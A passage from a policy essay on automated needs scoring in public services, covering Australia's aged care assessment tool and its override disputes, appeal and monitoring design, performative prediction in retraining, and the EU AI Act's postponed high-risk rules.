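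The department also relies on the size of its trial, which collected 22,002 assessments in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data and found that fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, had taken each of the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for them. Few people took the cognitive tests until the department reminded assessors halfway through. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine funding. The government went on to remove the human decision-maker, although Taylor Fry's review hadn't covered whether the system was good enough for that.

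An expert critique in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound. This may be too pessimistic, since random errors partly cancel out when a formula combines many answers. A more serious objection in the same article is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people later use. Without that evidence, nobody can tell whether assessors who disagree with the formula are usually right.

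### Reviews, a Senate bill and the Ombudsman

People who disagree with their class have 28 days to request a review in writing. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests by the middle of 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* gives the period as five months, which would mean that requests were arriving about 14 times as fast as in 2024–25. Batt is a member of parliament who wants overrides restored, but the figures came from department officials.

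By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 without a published outcome. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they are known to have ruled on. The figures at the earlier Senate hearing were 24 changes among 181 finalised requests, but that total may also have included withdrawn and invalid ones.

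People with a plainly wrong result are the most likely to complain, so we can't infer that 59% of all classes were mistaken. The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of errors. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they kept up a similar rate, only a very small share of people asked for a review. Many of the others may have been content, and some were probably too ill to write a letter.

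Against the government's wishes, the Senate passed a bill on 2 July 2026 to restore the override (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the bill would let assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, require more transparent notices, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a backdated reassessment. The government offered human intervention only in "outlier" cases. By late October, the law still didn't let assessors replace a result.

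The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had meanwhile made it easier to reopen an assessment. The June 2026 edition of its *Aged Care Assessment Manual* has new guidance on how delegates can return an assessment to the assessor for amendment. Sector experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called the new editing function a workaround.

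Amendment is the right remedy when the assessor recorded something incorrectly. But if every answer is true and the class is still too low, the assessor can raise it only by changing a true answer to a false one. An assessor who refuses to do this can't help, so a ban on open overrides may encourage the people the system relies on for facts to misreport them, disguising overrides as corrections.

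The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main finding was that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The public couldn't tell how answers produced results, and the department hadn't complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The Ombudsman called for a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

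The Ombudsman's investigation makes a strong case against the way the government used the tool, but it didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. The Ombudsman also pointed out that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

EconoTimes reports that the department did not commit to such a law and instead pointed to its escalation process, which covers only complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of the year. Neither side can show how many exceptions there should be until someone compares a sample of results with independent clinical assessments.

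The same question will soon arise for disabled people. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes how the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, is moving towards software that generates a person's budget after a needs assessment, which critics call "robo-planning". A disability budget may have to cover very unusual combinations of needs, so the scheme has at least as much reason as aged care to settle the rules for overrides before it starts using the software.

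### Upward only, or both ways

The Senate's bill would let assessors correct only underestimates. This protects claimants from an assessor under pressure to save money, and it suits a service whose worst failure is leaving someone without care. But it also stops assessors from correcting overestimates, so their corrections can only raise spending. Assessors meet the people who want more help, but not the people who wait longer when others get more. If the budget is fixed and assessors move 100 people up a class worth an extra $5,000 a year each, that uses $500,000 that would have paid for 25 packages of $20,000.

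Whether an upward override is the cautious choice also depends on the good.

| System | Effect of raising a score | Who bears the cost if the override is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Home care on a fixed budget | More funding for one person | People still waiting |
| Public housing | A better place on the list | The household that loses its place |
| Child-welfare screening | An investigation | The family under investigation |

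In child welfare, staff need to be able to move a score in either direction, and someone should check changes both up and down, because a mistaken downward override can leave a child in danger. In home care, upward-only overrides are reasonable if the operator sets money aside for them and publishes the amount. Any reduction should then require a new assessment in which the claimant can answer the evidence. For public flats, the distinction between upward and downward overrides largely disappears, because raising one household's priority lowers another's.

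### Reasons, a second reviewer and a log

An override needs a written reason that names a fact, gives the evidence for it, and connects it to the operator's definition of need. "The husband who washed her went into hospital on Monday" meets this standard, but "deserving family" doesn't. Writing the reason down also shows when an override is the wrong remedy. If the form contains a mistake, staff should correct the form. If a caseworker thinks the authority should house families before single people, she disagrees with the objective and shouldn't use overrides to change it one case at a time.

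A second reviewer can stop many unjustified overrides while refusing few justified ones. Suppose staff request 100 overrides, of which 80 are justified. A reviewer who approves 95% of the justified requests and 25% of the unjustified ones lets through 76 justified overrides and 5 unjustified ones. The unjustified share falls from 20% to about 6%, but four people with a good case are refused and will have to appeal. The reviewer should assess the facts before seeing the first caseworker's proposal, since otherwise the second opinion may simply repeat the first.

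Reviewing every assessment this way would usually be too slow. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. Reviewing only proposed overrides would take far less staff time. In an emergency, a single caseworker could raise someone's care funding at once and have the decision reviewed within days, because the operator can adjust later payments. An override that changes who receives a donor heart has to be reviewed before the transplant, which can't be reversed.

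The log should keep the original result, the new one, the reason, the time and the names of the people involved. It should also record refused requests and any answer that staff changed after seeing the result. Recording changed answers would expose the concealed overrides that a ban encourages. Australia's system already asks assessors for a reason whenever they use the limited override that remains, and the department said it would monitor those uses. If managers treat every override as a breach of discipline, staff will stop making them, and the log will then make it look as if the score is never wrong.

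### Appeals that can change the answer

A claimant can challenge a decision only if she knows what it was based on. If she is placed in class 3, a useful notice would state that the assessor recorded her as able to wash without help, that this answer kept her out of class 4, and that she can send a nurse's letter if the answer is wrong. The class alone would give her almost nothing to challenge. Software can find the answers that determined her class by changing one answer at a time and recalculating.

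Outside experts need enough detail to reproduce results. Australia's rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the equations for the compounding factors. In an internal email of October 2025, an official argued that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department published more about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure that outsiders could reproduce a result from the new material. The department could settle this by giving outside experts the answers from a few hundred anonymised assessments and checking whether they arrive at the same classes as the tool.

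The person who hears an appeal must also be able to depart from the formula. If she can only check the answers and rerun the calculation, she will correct typing errors but uphold every wrong decision caused by the formula itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a short report prompted by one man's complaint, makes the more basic point that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions at all.

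People should be able to appeal by phone or through a relative or advocate, because those with the greatest needs are often the least able to write a letter within 28 days. Craig Gear, who heads Australia's Older Persons Advocacy Network, wants the new escalation process to involve independent advocates and to take account of changes in a person's circumstances. The second request matters a great deal for anyone whose illness is getting worse, because she can win a three-month appeal and still receive too little care if the reviewer considers only her condition on the day of the assessment.

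## Monitoring and changing the system after launch

A successful appeal corrects one person's result. If hundreds of people win appeals for the same reason, the system itself probably has a fault, which may have developed after launch. A score that identified the neediest households in its first year can do much worse in its third, even if nobody has changed the formula.

### Where drift comes from

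| Source of drift | Example | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| The population changes | A factory closes and its workers apply for flats | The mix of claimants shifts, even in features that people can't change, such as age |
| People respond to the score | Hospitals fit more balloon pumps once the rules reward them | Easily changed features shift, and scores bunch at the cutoff |
| The recorded outcome changes meaning | Shelters start counting people on friends' sofas as homeless | The recorded outcome jumps on one date, but assessors find no change in need |
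| The threshold moves with the budget | The authority has 15 flats instead of 20 | Scores stay the same, but the lowest successful score rises |
| Software or models change | A supplier updates the language model that reads letters | Stored test cases get different scores |

The average score alone can't distinguish a real rise in need from gaming or a change in the software. Suppose the share of households scoring 9 rises from 20% to 30%. If need has really risen, in-depth assessments will confirm it. If households are gaming the score, assessors will find some with a score of 9 and a need of 6. If stored cases from last year also score higher when rescored, the software has changed.

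Budget changes are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. In Ferzana's simulation of scans and beds, the advantage of ranking patients by expected gain over treating those above a risk threshold grew as capacity shrank. A housing rule that was good enough when flats were plentiful may therefore need replacing after a budget cut.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

Operators usually respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data, which can go wrong if the model caused the drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

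In housing, acting on a prediction can make it false. Suppose that before launch, households with a certain history spent nine months of the year homeless. The model predicts nine months for new households of this kind, and the authority houses everyone with a prediction above six. The flats keep them housed, so the next year's records show no months of homelessness. A model retrained on that year predicts zero, so the authority refuses the next such households, and they spend nine months homeless. The predictions then alternate between nine and zero for as long as the authority retrains the model on only the latest year's records.

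Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining settles down. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once the operator uses that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a case z. Each retraining picks

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the lowest error on the data it produces. Retraining always reaches a single stable point if

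ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, five retrainings cut the distance to 1/32 or less of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one assumption is missing. In the housing case, a tiny change in the prediction around six months decides whether a household gets a flat, so the data jump and no value of ε is large enough.

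### Stable models that serve need badly

A stable model predicts its own data well, but those data may be a poor record of need. Suppose staff visit only households with a predicted need above 5, and record a need of 2 for everyone else. The 20 households with need 9 have few records, so the model predicts 2 for them. Staff don't visit them and record 2, so each retraining confirms the prediction. The flats go to households with need 6, which meets 120 points of need instead of 180, yet the model's measured error is zero. A model that started by predicting 9 for the neediest households would also have been stable, because staff would have visited them and recorded their need.

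A model's predictions can also become accurate because they cause harm. This example adapts one from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose landlords can see tenants' risk scores, and one group of tenants has a 70% chance of becoming homeless if their score is 50%. Each extra point on the score makes landlords warier and adds a fifth of a point to the real risk. A model trained on the old data predicts 70%, which raises the risk to 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74% and the risk to 74.8%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%. The prediction then matches the real risk, but five more in every hundred of these tenants become homeless than if their score had stayed at 50%.

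Choosing the model with the lowest error after launch would make this worse. If the other half of tenants have a neutral risk of 30% and landlords favour them in the same way, the lowest-error model predicts about 83% for the high-risk half and pushes their real risk to nearly 77%. Its average error is lower because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. The operator therefore has to measure need separately, however well the model predicts.

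### Later results on retraining

A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, covers later extensions of the theory to several decision-makers, delayed effects, and models trained on their own output. Retraining a model on its own output stabilizes if that output is a small enough share of the training data. This matters to an agency whose language model drafts case notes that later become training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for language models.

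Sometimes no single stable model exists, or finding one is computationally intractable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that an operator can still get stability by choosing at random among a series of models. The series must come from a no-regret method, one whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest year's, can be such a method. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond to predictions.

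Including all past years in the data would end the prediction's swings between nine and zero, but it wouldn't house the right people. The prediction would settle around six months, the cutoff for a flat. These households spend nine months homeless in years when the authority refuses them and none in years when it houses them, so an average of six means it refuses them about two years out of three, even though their need is 9.

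### The missing outcome

The authority should instead predict what would happen to each household without a flat. But it never sees this for the households it houses, or how the households it refuses would have fared with a flat. If a refused household spends six months homeless, a flat might have prevented all six months or only one. An operator that defines need as benefit has to know both outcomes for each household, but it can observe only one.

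Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Comparing pupils just either side of the cutoff can show what the help achieves, as long as nobody has manipulated the scores. Farina and Perdomo describe research on schools in Wisconsin, where pupils below such a cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those above it. The operator learns little from this comparison about people far from the cutoff.

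Breaking ties by lottery also provides evidence, without a separate experiment. If 30 households with a need score of 6 enter a lottery for five flats, only chance separates the winners from the losers, so later differences between them show how a flat affects such households.

### The price of a random reserve

To learn about everyone else, the authority can hold back a small reserve of flats to allocate at random. Before using the scores, it draws one household from all 100 and gives it a flat, then allocates the other 19 by need. The drawn household's expected need is 4.6, so the expected loss is 9 − 4.6 = 4.4 points out of 180, or about 2.4%. If the authority allocated the 19 flats first and drew from the remaining 81 households, the loss would rise to about 5.4 points.

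Reserving flats for a random draw loses fewer points when the score is imperfect. With the proxy that meets 156 points of need, the average flat meets 7.8 points, and a flat allocated at random meets 3.2 fewer. Limiting the draw to households with scores of 6 or 9 would reduce that loss to 1.8 points if the scores are correct, but it would exclude any household whose score is wrongly low.

The reserve produces evidence slowly. An authority that lets 400 flats a year would have 20 lottery winners after one year. If about half of them kept their homes, the margin of error would be around 22 percentage points, falling to 10 after five years. Small authorities would have to pool their results. The reserve also provides little evidence about how the neediest households fare without a flat, because nearly all of them still get one.

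The fairness objection to a reserve is that in four rounds out of five, a household with need 9 loses a flat to someone with less need, while the knowledge gained mainly helps people who apply later. But a score that misses 40% of the neediest households already leads to mistaken refusals, and the reserve gives those households a chance. For flats, a reserve seems defensible if the score is unproven, ties don't provide enough evidence, and the authority publishes the draw and sets an end date. The authority should first house anyone in immediate danger. Better predictions for future patients don't justify a reserve of donor hearts, because the person who loses out may die within days.

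### What to monitor

In-depth reassessment is the main part of a monitoring plan because it measures need without relying on the score. The authority should regularly repeat the blind assessments used to test the score before launch, with a new random sample each time.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average assessed need at each score | It moves over time or differs between groups |
| Exclusion and inclusion errors, by group | Either error rises, even if the overall rate is steady |
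| Claims just either side of each cutoff | One side has many more than a smooth pattern would give |
| Overrides and appeals, by office and reason | The rate or the success rate changes suddenly in either direction |
| Scores of stored test cases | Any score changes without an approved release |

A fall in appeals may only mean that people have stopped believing an appeal can work. The operator should also avoid inspecting on a predictable schedule, because people can time their decisions around it, as US heart hospitals may do with their reporting deadlines.

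Warning levels have to allow for chance. Suppose the authority reassesses 250 households each quarter, of which about 50 belong to the neediest fifth, and the usual exclusion error is 40%. Chance alone would push the measured error to 50% or more in about one in ten quarters, and to 56% or more in fewer than one in fifty. The authority could therefore investigate at 50% and stop using the score at 56%. Bunching can be checked in a similar way. If 200 households score close to the cutoff and the pattern is smooth, about 100 should fall on each side, and a split of 130 to 70 is very unlikely to happen by chance.

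Some events should stop the system without waiting for a sample, such as an unexplained change in the stored cases or proof that a data source is matching the wrong people. The operator should list these events before launch and give someone with no savings target the power to stop the system, since Robodebt's managers ignored the results of their own pilot.

The service has to keep running if the operator stops using the score. Anagnostides and colleagues report that among the most urgent US heart transplant candidates, nearly 14% of deaths on the waiting list came within a week of the patient joining it. The operator therefore needs a fallback that staff have practised using, such as the previous version or a short points formula.

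### Controlling changes

When monitoring finds a fault, the operator has to repair it without quietly changing the objective. The operator should number and date each version of the written objective, publicly explain what changed, and state which version each software release implements. The study of Peru's poverty-targeting system described by LSE leads to a similar recommendation, that such systems stay open to "scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge".

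Changes to the weights and changes to the budget need separate approval. A budget cut from 20 flats to 15 moves the cutoff but keeps households in the same order, while a new weight can change that order. The operator can check for this by ranking the same past cases with both versions of the system. If any household changes places, the change is more than a budget cut, and the body that approved the objective should examine it. Without that review, a finance department could slip a term for likely arrears into a package of savings.

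Old cases also help staff check the quality of a new version. Suppose the authority reruns 1,000 past claims for 200 flats, and the new version would give 30 of the flats to different households. Staff should look up the assessed need of the 30 households that gain and the 30 that lose, and check whether the losers come mostly from one group, which a higher average accuracy could hide.

Reruns can't show how people will respond to the new version. This is why a forecast based on past treatment missed the rise in high-priority heart listings. The authority should therefore try the change in a few randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest before releasing it everywhere.

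An outside auditor should choose the sample for reassessment and have access to the inputs, the training label and the override log. If the operator chooses the cases, it can leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditor should publish its findings without needing the operator's permission, and the supplier shouldn't pay for the audit.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who qualifies for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists examples, including ranking applicants for social housing by urgency, sharing out limited hours of home care and flagging possible fraud. Fraud flagging counts as high-risk even though a caseworker then takes over, because a flag can delay or stop a payment.

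Tools that only translate an application or summarise medical reports can be exempt from the high-risk rules if a caseworker reviews the information. A language model that extracts facts for a fixed formula might therefore be exempt when staff check every entry, but probably not when its entries go straight into the score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) don't settle such cases, since they are explicitly not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

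The Act is also limited to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. It probably doesn't cover a formula written entirely by hand. Robodebt's averaging was that kind of formula, so a government could repeat Robodebt's central mistake without breaking the high-risk rules.

The European Commission's *Article 26* will require an agency that uses a high-risk system to have competent people oversee it, monitor how it operates, control its input data, report serious problems, and notify people affected by its decisions. Public authorities must also register their use of the system. They must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* extends this duty to private bodies that provide public services such as housing.

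Agencies must keep logs for at least six months, which is too short to monitor need. If need means months of homelessness in the year after a decision, an agency that deleted its logs after six months would lose its record of each decision before it knew the outcome.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

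| Date | What applies to public-benefit systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for new systems, and for older ones whose design changes significantly after this date |
| 2 August 2030 | The same rules for all other high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

These dates give agencies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. A system in use before December 2027 can run until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules, unless someone significantly redesigns it. An agency that finds a serious bias in 2028 might prefer a small patch to a proper repair, because the repair would make all the rules apply sooner.

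The EU says the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly provided more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would have preferred lighter rules to rules that took effect sooner.

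Measuring errors by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data that European law normally restricts. The European Union's amendment widens an exception so that agencies using a system, not just its developers, can process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Agencies can use this exception now, without waiting until December 2027.

Nobody can yet measure how well agencies comply with the high-risk duties, because those duties haven't begun. Compliance under other rules has been mixed. Australia's aged care department still hadn't followed two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations three years after the commission reported. US organ procurement organisations more than halved their out-of-sequence offers within about a year after federal officials began monitoring them. Agencies can start this kind of oversight before the law requires it by publishing their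 error rates and inviting an auditor in.
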